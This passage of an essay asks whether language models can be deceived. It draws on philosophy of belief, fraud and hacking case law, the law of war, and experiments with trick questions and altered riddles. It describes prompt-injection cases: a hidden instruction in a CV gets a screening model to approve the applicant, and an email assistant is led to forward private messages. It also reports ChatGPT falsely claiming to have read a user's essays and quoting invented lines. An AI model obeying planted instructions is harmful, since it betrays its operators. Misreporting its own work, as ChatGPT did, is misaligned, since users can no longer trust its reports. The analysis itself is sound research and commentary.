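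The same answer rules out beliefs in a lot of older recruitment software. We don't need to attribute beliefs to a filter that adds a point whenever a CV contains "Python", because we can predict everything it does from that rule. We have no comparably short rule for predicting how a language model will respond to a sentence nobody has tried on it. An engineer may predict the response better by asking how a reader would respond if they believed the recruiter had written the sentence. Experiments are needed to test whether she does. Someone who could calculate every token in advance would not need to attribute that belief to the model, just as someone who could calculate the activity of every neuron in a human brain would not need to attribute beliefs to people.

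Interpretivism also requires something that counts as action. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, so an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together. A system that outputs one of two words gives an interpreter little action to interpret, but other systems do far more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated village in which one character, run by a language model with a written memory, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in the plan. Without the goal, little would connect those conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which divide a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails.

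They nevertheless call the evidence inconclusive. A user sets the agent's goals, and an agent without lasting memory starts each session afresh. More seriously, a small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs and desires that would explain all of it.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes setting aside whether models really have beliefs. A system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be read as a believer's under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. This definition matches the interpretivist account of belief but leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Chalmers acknowledges that models are inconsistent in some areas but thinks they are consistent enough in others to have many quasi-beliefs. An engineer can therefore say that the model quasi-believed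 the recruiter wanted this candidate approved, then discuss how to prevent that.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, could then be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. The answer to the thermometer objection works here too, since ELIZA's simple rules predict its replies better than attributing a desire to it does. Congdon also objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a real one. They must if the question is whether "the model believed it" is literally true, but the engineer doesn't have to wait for the answer. She should only avoid inferring "it has only quasi-beliefs" from "it has at least quasi-beliefs", because the claim that it has only quasi-beliefs denies that it has real ones and needs its own argument.

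Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that ChatGPT really has beliefs. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" (2025) is that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. Most defenders of belief in language models start with a theory of belief and check whether models satisfy it. Cappelen and Dever instead start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and they argue that anything that does so knows and wants things. If theories built around humans imply otherwise, they think philosophers should revise the theories.

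A critic will reply that ChatGPT only produces text that people can use as answers, so the first observation already assumes what is in dispute. Stone and Stojnić object that the thesis does not explain what an intention to communicate would be in a system whose workings we know. On their account, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is also true whether or not the system that output it knows anything, so one can accept the observation without accepting the conclusion.

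### The model, the character or the conversation

A model outputs a flat-earther's opinions when given one prompt and a geography teacher's when given another. If it has beliefs about the shape of the earth, they can't simply be the claims in its outputs.

Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot plays a character. They illustrated this with twenty questions. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object, tries to guess it and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If the software generates that last reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. The model had therefore not settled on an object, even though the character it was playing had one in mind.

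Some philosophers conclude that chatbots have beliefs only within a kind of fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs have meaning only within make-believe. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) develops the related idea that users make believe that the outputs are assertions by an agent with beliefs. Users need not notice that they are doing this, just as people can look for Orion's belt without reflecting that there is no hunter in the sky.

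*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* identifies a problem with comparing chatbots to fiction. Frodo can't respond to a reader, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just written. The post takes up Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart. The cart and the things in it that the customer will have to pay for are real, even though there is no metal trolley and the cart's data may be spread over machines around the world. Chalmers calls such things virtual entities. He argues that a chatbot user is also talking to a virtual entity, which is tied to the memory of one conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

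Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a similar answer to the problem of instability. A session that plays chess has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, while tomorrow's session may be the reverse. These would be two fairly consistent agents rather than one that keeps changing its mind. Alternatively, all the sessions might share a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case some of the contradictory outputs would be lies. Under the second proposal, but not the first, a model's inner states should stay the same while its statements vary.

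Assigning beliefs to conversations suits the recruiter's system well. Suppose it processes each CV in a separate run. Any belief it formed about an applicant would exist only during that run, and the same hidden sentence could work on the next CV. This approach also helps answer an objection from the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a state that can't change in response to evidence isn't a belief. Anything stored in the model's fixed weights would fail her test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the temporary states of a run do respond to evidence in the prompt. A belief about the applicant would be one of these temporary states.

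On the role-play account, the model was playing a screening assistant, and the assistant was deceived but the model wasn't, just as an actor who plays a dupe isn't deceived himself. But an actor has beliefs of his own apart from his character's, which a model may not have. The assistant's approval also had an effect outside the role-play, because a real person got an interview.

### "Hallucination" and "bullshit"

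In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. As Stone and Stojnić recount, ChatGPT produced lavish praise for pieces it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it had read every word, and quoted lines she had never written.

AI researchers call such inventions hallucinations. The term suggests seeing something that isn't there, which ChatGPT did not do. It also suggests a malfunction, but the software selects likely text by the same process when its output is true. Stone and Stojnić point out that saying ChatGPT invented a quotation also assumes that its other outputs can quote real sentences, so even critics who say this treat its output as meaningful.

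In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" as a replacement. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, even when it is true.

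Not caring about the truth sounds like an attitude, though, and critics who deny that models have attitudes can't attribute this one to them. If they mean that a model is indifferent only as a stone is, because it has no attitudes at all, then calling its output "bullshit" means that the process that selects the words doesn't check them against the facts. That claim about software doesn't require a mind. But the word then loses most of the contempt that makes it attractive, because that contempt is for people who could have cared about the truth.

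The claim that truth has no influence on a language model's output is less accurate than it was, even as a claim about software. Developers also reward answers that a program has checked and found correct, so truth has some influence on which outputs become likely, though how much varies by subject. Describing an invented quotation as "ChatGPT output a quotation that isn't in the essay" avoids both disputed words, and the writer knows what to look for.

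### What the model believed about the applicant

The hidden instruction and the made-up experience could each have given the recruiter's model a different false belief. Whether the model held either belief depends on which of three theories of belief one accepts.

An interpretivist looks for the belief that best predicts the system's behaviour. After reading the hidden instruction, the system might believe that the recruiter wants the applicant approved, or that the applicant is qualified. The output "approve" fits both beliefs, so the engineer could also ask the system to list the applicant's qualifications. If the list is short and accurate but the system still approves him, the belief about the recruiter is the better interpretation. If the list includes skills that aren't in the CV, the belief about his qualifications is better. If neither belief predicts the behaviour better than the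 rule that instruction-like text makes approval more likely, the interpretivist should say that the model acquired no false belief.

Made-up experience is an easier case. Suppose the applicant falsely claims five years as a site engineer. The system scores his experience highly, answers "five" when the recruiter asks how many years he has done the job, and recommends him for a senior post. We would expect the same from a human screener who believed the claim, so an interpretivist would have little reason to attribute the belief to the screener but not to the system.

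Representationalists, such as Fodor, hold that believing a claim takes more than matching behaviour. The system must also have an inner state that represents the claim and has the right effects on what the system does. On this view, the model may represent that the CV reports five years of experience, which is true, without representing that the applicant has five years of experience, which is false, and its outputs can hide the difference. The second representation would be a false belief only if the model relied on it in other outputs too. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that a believer must also mark claims internally as true or false, and note that researchers disagree about whether models do. For the hidden instruction, the relevant state would represent the sentence as the recruiter's.

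Eric Schwitzgebel's theory allows an answer between yes and no. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that he takes belief to involve three kinds of disposition: to behave in certain ways, to move to other mental states, and to have certain conscious experiences. A human screener who learned that the five years were invented might correct her score, start to doubt the rest of the CV and feel surprised. A model given the same information might output a lower score and flag other entries as doubtful. If it has no conscious experiences, it has only some of these dispositions and is a borderline case of a believer. It would then be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong to say that the made-up job tricked the model in the narrow sense.

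All three verdicts assume that the model's states can be about applicants and jobs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this, and say that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they concern which tokens tend to occur together. The closest thing to a belief in the recruiter's system would then be that "approve" was a likely next token. That belief would be true, because "approve" was a likely next token with the applicant's sentence in the prompt.

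## What courts and statutes say about deceiving a machine

Judges, unlike philosophers, can't leave open whether anyone can deceive a machine when a conviction or a billion-pound claim depends on the answer. English judges defined deception by its effect on a mind, then had to decide how to treat cases involving car parks, bank computers and order systems.

### English criminal law before and after 2006

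In *Re London and Globe Finance Corporation* (1903), Mr Justice Buckley held that to deceive is to induce "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false". He added that to defraud is to use deceit to make someone act to his own injury. The narrow sense of "trick" combines these definitions by requiring both a false belief and an action based on it.

The Theft Act 1968 made it a crime to obtain property by deception, so a defendant who had dealt only with a machine could argue that there was nobody to deceive. Lawyers cited *Davies v Flackett* (1973) for the rule that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind. The case concerned a driver who left an automatic car park without paying.

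In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004), a man awaiting extradition to Germany over the misuse of other people's passwords objected that he was accused of deceiving a machine. The High Court held that the car park case was no authority for the rule that a machine cannot be deceived. It also found that the alleged scheme had deceived human beings, which was enough for the offence.

Parliament then removed the problem by changing what prosecutors have to prove. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, the gain or loss need not happen. If someone misuses a credit card in a shop, it doesn't matter whether the shopkeeper believes the customer is authorised to use it. The victim's state of mind is therefore irrelevant even when the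 victim is a person.

Under section 2(5), a representation counts as made once someone submits it to a machine or other system that handles communications, whether or not a human is involved. The notes give the example of typing a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, was unsure whether a representation could be made to a machine but thought the provision unnecessary. The drafters included it anyway, and they kept the wording general because a false statement sent by post may also never reach a human.

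An applicant makes a false representation under this section if he invents five years as a site engineer and uploads his CV to the recruiter's system, hoping for the salary. A prosecutor must show what he knew and intended, but needn't show that the model believed him or even approved him. The hidden instruction is a harder case because "approve this candidate" is neither true nor false. The act covers implied representations, so the prosecutor could argue that the applicant implied the command came from the recruiter.

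Legislators in New South Wales widened the definition of "deception" itself in the state's Crimes Act to include causing a computer or other machine to make a response that the person has no authority to cause. According to the Australian law firm Stacklaw, prosecutors used this definition against a man who had withdrawn about two million dollars he didn't have. They needed it because he hadn't actually deceived the bank. A judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, but the Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted him in 2016.

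### Renault's computer and the pilots' discount

The Fraud Act deals with crimes. Someone who sues for deceit in the English civil courts must still prove that the false statement induced them to act, so it matters in those cases whether a machine can be deceived.

The question of whether a machine can be deceived arose in *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007). Renault UK offered discounts to members of the British Airline Pilots Association and their immediate families, and a company called Fleetpro handled the orders. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that Fleetpro ordered 217 cars in ten months, only three of them for people entitled to the discount. Fleetpro's sole director, Russell Thoms, was passing the discount on to internet brokers, who resold the cars to the public. He emailed each order to a Renault sales executive with a code for the pilots'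 scheme. The executive printed the email, and his assistant typed the order into the computer. The judge called her "the last human brain in contact with the claim", and everything after that was automatic.

Judge Richard Seymour saw no objection in principle to holding that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine, provided that the machine acts for the claimant and is set up to process the transaction differently if given the correct information. Renault's computer met this condition because it would not have given the pilots' discount on an order without the pilots' code.

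This test compares two inputs and doesn't depend on what the computer believed. The people at Renault may not have had a false belief either. Seymour found that two employees had either understood perfectly well what Fleetpro was doing or deliberately ignored the obvious. A comparable scheme for Microsoft had produced five sales in three years. Seymour nevertheless held that Renault UK had relied on the false codes, following a 1914 ruling that a deceiver is liable even if the victim's agent knew the truth.

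Renault lost the case anyway. It had made a profit on every car, and most of the cars would never have been built without the orders, so it couldn't show a loss. The lawyer Helen Hart therefore described the ruling on machines as interesting but "not strictly a precedent" in SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007).

### How the Danish tax authority lost £1.4 billion without being deceived

A much larger case tested the idea in October 2025. Danish companies withheld 27% of their dividends as tax, and some foreign investors, such as US pension funds, could claim the money back. Between 2012 and 2015 a group of traders, the best known being Sanjay Shah, arranged share deals around dividend dates that generated thousands of refund claims. The Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid 4,170 of them, worth about £1.4 billion in total, though none was valid. SKAT sued in London, alleging that the traders had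 tricked it with false statements about who owned the shares and what tax had been withheld.

In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Andrew Baker of the Commercial Court endorsed the reasoning in *Renault* and explained it more fully. Suppose an online form has a box that applicants tick to state that a fact is true, and the software rejects any form without the tick. The designers required the tick because they expected applicants to be making that statement. Baker calls this "anticipatory reliance". It becomes actual reliance when the software accepts a form with a false tick, which he calls "systemic reliance".

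He then applied the same reasoning to people. If a clerk only checks that the box contains a tick, the false statement can still induce the acceptance, even if the clerk never thought about what the tick meant or completely misunderstood it. On this account, whether the statement induced the acceptance depends on why someone set up the process that way, not on what the clerk thought.

This was important because SKAT's "system" was mostly one man, although the law firm Dechert calls it "largely automated" in *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026). The judgment describes a clerk, Sven Nielsen, who had learned the job informally in the 1980s and by 2015 was processing 70 to 80 claims a day. He checked that the claimant had sent the right form and a note recording a dividend payment, that the figures were consistent, and that the claimant's country had a suitable tax treaty. If so, SKAT paid. Baker rejected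 SKAT's argument that Nielsen had understood the documents to make the alleged statements and had relied on them.

SKAT could still have won by showing that the people who designed the process had relied on those statements. It called no witness who could say so, and its own records suggested the opposite. In 2006, a French company had claimed more than half of all the tax due on one Danish company's dividend. Officials discussed at length how share lending and short-term trades could produce unjustified claims, and noted that the usual documents didn't reveal such trades. SKAT later simplified the form. In 2012, an official wrote that he "dare not quantify our losses" from unjustified refunds. By 2015, the disputed claims alone amounted to 75% of the tax on Carlsberg's dividend.

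Baker concluded that most of the alleged statements had never been made. Some agents may have made one of them, about withheld tax, in their cover letters, but Nielsen ignored those letters. SKAT would have paid even if the letters had said that the client had received only a compensation payment in place of a dividend, whereas Renault's computer would have treated a truthful order differently.

According to the Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025), SKAT's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and the traders exploited them without misleading SKAT. Deceiving a system means getting it to act through a falsehood, while exploiting it only requires finding a difference between what it does and what its owner wants. Shah himself compared SKAT's process to a sign in the street inviting people to help themselves.

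A system with poor security can be deceived, provided that a false statement affects what it does. Baker says explicitly that a fraudster can't defend himself by arguing that the victim should have noticed the fraud. Dechert therefore goes too far in concluding that the inadequacy of an automated system "will be fatal" to a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation.

Dechert reports that SKAT obtained permission to appeal the ruling in January 2026 and that the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027. The Supreme Court revived SKAT's separate claim against the broker MCML in July 2026, and that claim will also go to trial, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court narrows issue estoppel doctrine in Skatteforvaltningen v MCML ruling*.

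A Danish court sentenced Shah to 12 years in prison in 2024 for defrauding the state of nine billion kroner. His appeal began in November 2026, according to B.T.'s *Sanjay Shahs forsvar har nyt kort på hånden i ankesag* (2026). The conviction doesn't formally contradict the English judgment, because Baker had to apply English law to the particular false statements that SKAT alleged, and he treated the findings of foreign courts as inadmissible.

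### Did the applicant deceive the system or exploit it?

The recruiter's engineer can run the same comparison on her model. To test the made-up experience, she removes the false claim and runs the CV again. To test the hidden instruction, she leaves it in but labels it, truthfully, as written by the applicant. The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones.

| What the applicant added | Probability of "approve" as submitted | Probability with the truth supplied | Result |
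|---|---|---|---|
| Five invented years of experience | 0.75 | 0.20 | The falsehood made a difference |
| Hidden instruction, model sensitive to who wrote it | 0.75 | 0.20 | The false appearance of authority made a difference |
| Hidden instruction, model not sensitive to who wrote it | 0.75 | 0.75 | The applicant exploited the model |

In the last row, the model is like SKAT's process. It outputs "approve" after any text worded as an instruction, whoever wrote it, so passing the sentence off as the recruiter's makes no difference. The applicant has found a weakness, so "exploited" describes what he did better than "deceived".

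The comparison is more complicated if the software draws its output at random, because a candidate with a 0.20 probability of approval might have been approved anyway. If the false appearance of authority never turns an approval into a rejection, the share of approvals it causes is 1 − 0.20/0.75, or about 73%. English civil courts decide facts on the balance of probabilities, so this would be enough to show that the false appearance probably caused the approval. If the label reduced the probability only to 0.50, the share would be 33%, and the firm would find it harder to prove causation. But judges presume that a fraudulent statement had its intended effect unless the evidence shows otherwise, and Baker notes that this presumption is very difficult to rebut.

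The firm would also have to show what its designers were relying on. For made-up experience, it has better evidence than SKAT did, because it told the model in writing to score each CV against the job's requirements. That instruction only makes sense if the firm expected applicants to describe their experience truthfully. It is less clear what anyone assumed about commands inside CVs, because the model's response to them comes from training and nobody wrote a rule for it. Dechert warns that businesses that can't explain how their AI systems work will struggle to prove that someone deceived them.

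### Tricking and hacking in the United States

American lawyers have approached the same problem through hacking law. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, to obtain information. It also prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization.

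In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues asked whether these words cover someone who misleads a machine-learning system without breaking into it. In one hypothetical case, an abusive man buys a television advertisement containing a sound that means nothing to people but makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location. In another, the founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars mistake them for speed limit signs, and someone is injured.

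Both men arguably broke the law. The sound is a command sent to a protected computer, and the altered sign sends false information to the car. If either man had caused the same harm by breaking into the software, the act would almost certainly apply. But neither bypassed a security measure, and the voice assistant received the sound through the channel its makers intended for commands. It also seems a stretch to call paint on a road sign a "transmission".

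Calo and colleagues point out that a broad reading would be hard to limit. A shoplifter who wears make-up to defeat facial recognition has also given a computer misleading input, and so has a traveller who wears it at an airport to protect her privacy. A court that treated altering a stop sign as hacking would need a principled reason not to treat wearing make-up the same way.

They also discuss a case in which the defendant told no lie. In *United States v. Kane* (2015), a gambler had found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the act, because he hadn't circumvented any security. He had exploited the machine much as the traders exploited SKAT. In another of the hypotheticals, teenagers train a credit-scoring model to treat skateboarders as cautious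 by submitting thousands of skateboarding pictures rated "risk averse". Their case is harder to classify because they use the system as its designers invited the public to, but their ratings are false.

The Supreme Court later narrowed part of the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. This makes the act hard to apply to our job applicant, who sent a CV through the normal channel and obtained no information from the firm's computer. A prosecutor would have a better case against someone whose hidden instruction made an email assistant forward private messages, because the attacker had no right to see them. But the defence could reply that the assistant was authorized to open the messages and that the attacker never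 accessed the mailbox directly.

The act's provision on damage covers sending a command that damages a computer, and a hidden instruction is literally a command. But the act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and it is debatable whether one wrong approval impairs a system's integrity. Liability also generally requires a serious consequence, such as $5,000 in losses or a threat to public safety, which one undeserved interview is unlikely to cause.

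Calo and colleagues saw practical consequences in whether tricking a system counts as hacking. If it does, researchers who test AI products for weaknesses may fear prosecution, since the act has no exception for research. If it doesn't, companies may have less reason to make their products hard to trick, because US regulators have punished weak security on the assumption that hacking means breaking in. Calo and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat poor resistance to known tricks as an unfair practice without calling the tricks hacking. The developer's responsibility is also at issue in California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which alleges inadequate safeguards.

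### False signals in war

The law of war's rule against perfidy expressly mentions belief. Perfidy means abusing an enemy's respect for protected status in order to attack, for example by pretending to surrender or misusing the red cross. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions describes it as inviting an adversary's confidence "to lead him to believe" that he must give protection, with intent to betray that confidence.

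In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei ask what happens when the adversary is a machine. In their example, a surveillance system detects a convoy broadcasting humanitarian codes and moving like a medical evacuation. The system classifies the convoy as medical, without any human misreading a signal, and a connected weapons system holds its fire. Minutes later, the convoy's uncrewed vehicles launch armed drones that kill and injure the defenders.

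White and his co-authors agree with the critics of human words on the central point, writing that "a fooled AI system does not believe" and that it doesn't trust either. They still call it "fooled", and they argue that it can rely on a signal in a functional sense. A system does so if the signal causes it to act as the law requires towards someone with protected status, for instance by suppressing an attack that would otherwise be lawful. On this view the convoy's commanders committed perfidy, and they had the intention the crime requires.

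They argue mainly from the purpose of the rule. Soldiers spare ambulances because they can usually trust the markings. If commanders could lawfully fake those markings to deceive a machine, an army that built its systems to spare medical convoys would endanger its own troops. It would then have a reason to make the systems ignore the markings, which would put real ambulances at risk.

But a rule's purpose can also be a reason to amend the rule rather than stretch its words. This objection is stronger in a criminal trial, because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids extending them by analogy. A prosecutor could do without functional reliance if a human commander had read the system's report and believed it, since the convoy would then have deceived a person through a machine. The proposal matters most when no human took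 part in the decision to hold fire.

Functional reliance is also broader than Baker's systemic reliance. White and his co-authors consider an attacker who broadcasts apparently random noise that makes the enemy's system output "medical convoy". They would count this as perfidy if the attacker planned it, because the effect is like that of a false emblem. Baker's approach would require a false statement, and proof that the system's designers expected people who sent such input to be making that statement. Designers don't expect noise to mean "medical convoy", so a deliberate attack with noise looks more like exploitation, even though it kills soldiers in the same way. White and his co-authors have a reason to ignore the difference, because they want to protect the restraint that the attacker abuses, but an English judge in a deceit case has to decide whether a lie caused a loss.

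### Legal definitions and ordinary words

Lawmakers define words for particular purposes, and their definitions often differ from what the words mean elsewhere. The US hacking statute excludes hand-held calculators from its definition of "computer", but that doesn't settle whether a calculator is a computer in the ordinary sense. The New South Wales definition allows a court to find "deception" where nobody said anything false. An English speaker could still deny that the bank customer had deceived anyone without misusing the word.

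The Fraud Act is even weaker evidence about the word. Section 2(5) provides only that a representation "may be regarded as" made when someone submits it to a device. A jury can therefore convict the applicant who invented his experience without deciding whether he deceived the model, and a critic who insists that he did not deceive it can support the conviction.

Judges' reasoning is better evidence because judges often explain themselves in ordinary language. Seymour spoke of misrepresentations made to a machine, and Baker wrote of being "tricked into paying by falsehoods". But neither attributed a belief to a computer. Seymour treated the machine as acting for Renault, and Baker looked for reliance in the decisions of the people who designed the process. Their reasoning supports saying that the applicant tricked the firm through its model, but it doesn't settle whether the model believed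 him.

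## Experiments with trick questions, false premises and social pressure

The recruiter needs to know which CVs will mislead her model next, but she may not need to know whether it believed the applicant. Words like "fooled" will help her if models go wrong on the same inputs as people, because she can then predict their failures by imagining a careless colleague. Otherwise, those words will lead her to check the wrong CVs.

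Researchers can test this by giving people and models the same questions, and psychologists already have a stock of questions that mislead people.

### How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. To test whether models do the same, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 50 new questions of this type, so that models couldn't simply repeat answers from their training text. One asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. They put the questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They also gave 500 people one such question each, along with three short maths puzzles.

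People pointed out the false premise in 26% of cases and gave the tempting answer in 64%. The last version of GPT-3 before ChatGPT pointed it out in 18% and gave the tempting answer in 72%. GPT-4 pointed it out in 88%. The smallest models mostly gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers, so a model has to be fairly capable to make this mistake.

The maths puzzles gave a similar result. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30. People gave the tempting answer to 55% of the puzzles, GPT-3 to 80% and GPT-4 to none. Expecting a model to fall for trick questions as people do would have been roughly right in 2022, but a few months later it would have greatly overestimated how often GPT-4 failed.

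Hagendorff and colleagues counted "Antoni Gaudí" as falling for the question only if the model could give the church's location in a fresh conversation. GPT-3's mistakes were therefore not due to ignorance, and neither are most people's. Someone who answers "two" will say Noah if a friend asks her a minute later who built the ark. We still say that the question tricked her, so even a person can be tricked without being left with a lasting false belief.

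In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), two of the same researchers, Hagendorff and Fabi, explain GPT-3's mistakes without mentioning belief. They point out that the words in a question make related words more likely in the answer. People also rarely answer a question by challenging it, so the training text contains few examples of that. This explanation suggests asking the model to challenge the question. When Hagendorff and colleagues added an instruction to check the question for invalid assumptions, GPT-3's share of correct answers rose from 18% to 54%.

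### Users who insist on something false

Many users ask questions that contain their own mistakes. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to an insistent demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and three open models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

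Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five kinds of query, and 37% to 70% for the most insistent kind. Insistence also made the models more likely to agree with true claims, so it seems to push the output towards agreement whether or not the claim is true.

The two most insistent queries change the task as well as the level of pressure, because they ask for a piece of writing that argues for the claim. A model that complies may not have been fooled or given in to pressure, just as a ghostwriter can produce a one-sided article for a client without being fooled or worn down. A cleaner comparison is between the neutral question and one in which the user takes the claim for granted and asks about the evidence. The users in this experiment also insist from the start, and none of them pushes back after receiving a correct answer, which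 would better test whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure.

Models differ greatly in how they respond to false assumptions. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of them, while a Mistral model went along with 92%. Like people, language models vary too much for "gullible" to be an informative description of them all. Neither of these experiments shows how a human adviser would have handled the same queries.

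### Riddles with the trick removed

In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs by changing a few words in well-known riddles. They gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each. They also gave 100 people at Princeton University six items each. The participants wrote their answers on paper with no time limit.

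| | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

All nine models did worse on the easy versions of the riddles, which have no trick. About 91% of their mistakes on these came from looking for a clever answer when a plain one would do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every riddle but only about a third of the easy versions. Thinking of the model as a colleague is badly misleading here, because we would expect a person that good at riddles to solve the easy versions too.

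The likely cause is that the models had seen the originals in training. When Fascendini and colleagues supplied the first 40% of each genuine riddle, some models completed up to 43% of them almost word for word. The better a model could recall a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones.

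The comparison with people has a weakness, because the models had already encountered many of the riddles and the people hadn't. The researchers excluded the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might also answer the altered version by saying that the horse is called Friday. Researchers could test this by teaching people the originals before giving them the altered versions. The models also didn't use extended reasoning, which might have let them correct a first answer.

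In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on 97 famous puzzles and trivial versions of them. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, which shifts all three remainders after division by 3 in the same way. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, two counts would be 0 and have the same remainder. The puzzle is trivial if it starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, because they can pair off with the 15 yellow ones, leaving all the chameleons maroon.

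OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the original puzzles but only 74% of the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94% to 63%, and the older GPT-4o's from 75% to 20%. Malek and colleagues then reworded 64 of the trivial puzzles, turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams when they meet. Every model did better on the reworded puzzles than on the trivial versions that resembled the originals. The rewording didn't change the logic, so the resemblance must have caused at least some of the mistakes.

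Pictures can have a similar effect. Fascendini and colleagues describe a study by Tomer Ullman in which models that process images reported optical illusions in pictures that only resembled famous illusions, including one whose lines really did differ in length. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), researchers falsely told Anthropic's Claude models which side of a picture was slightly larger, then asked which side looked larger. On ordinary pictures, Claude Sonnet usually chose the side named in the false statement. On pictures of classic illusions, it mostly chose the side that looks larger to people, despite the statement.

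These results don't rule out human words altogether. The human description "the model mistook it for the famous puzzle" predicts the failures well, while "the model is good at riddles" predicts them badly. In input-output terms, when a text resembles a well-known one, the model is more likely to produce the well-known continuation. The advantage of this version is that an engineer can see from it what to measure, namely how common the original is and how closely the new text resembles it.

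### Irrelevant details and changes that shouldn't matter

Critics often argue that a system that really reasoned wouldn't be thrown off by details that don't affect the answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which became a standard example, changed the names and numbers in school maths problems. Accuracy fell, especially when the numbers changed, and the paper concluded that models lacked genuine reasoning.

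That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and the harder arithmetic explained half of the remaining cases.

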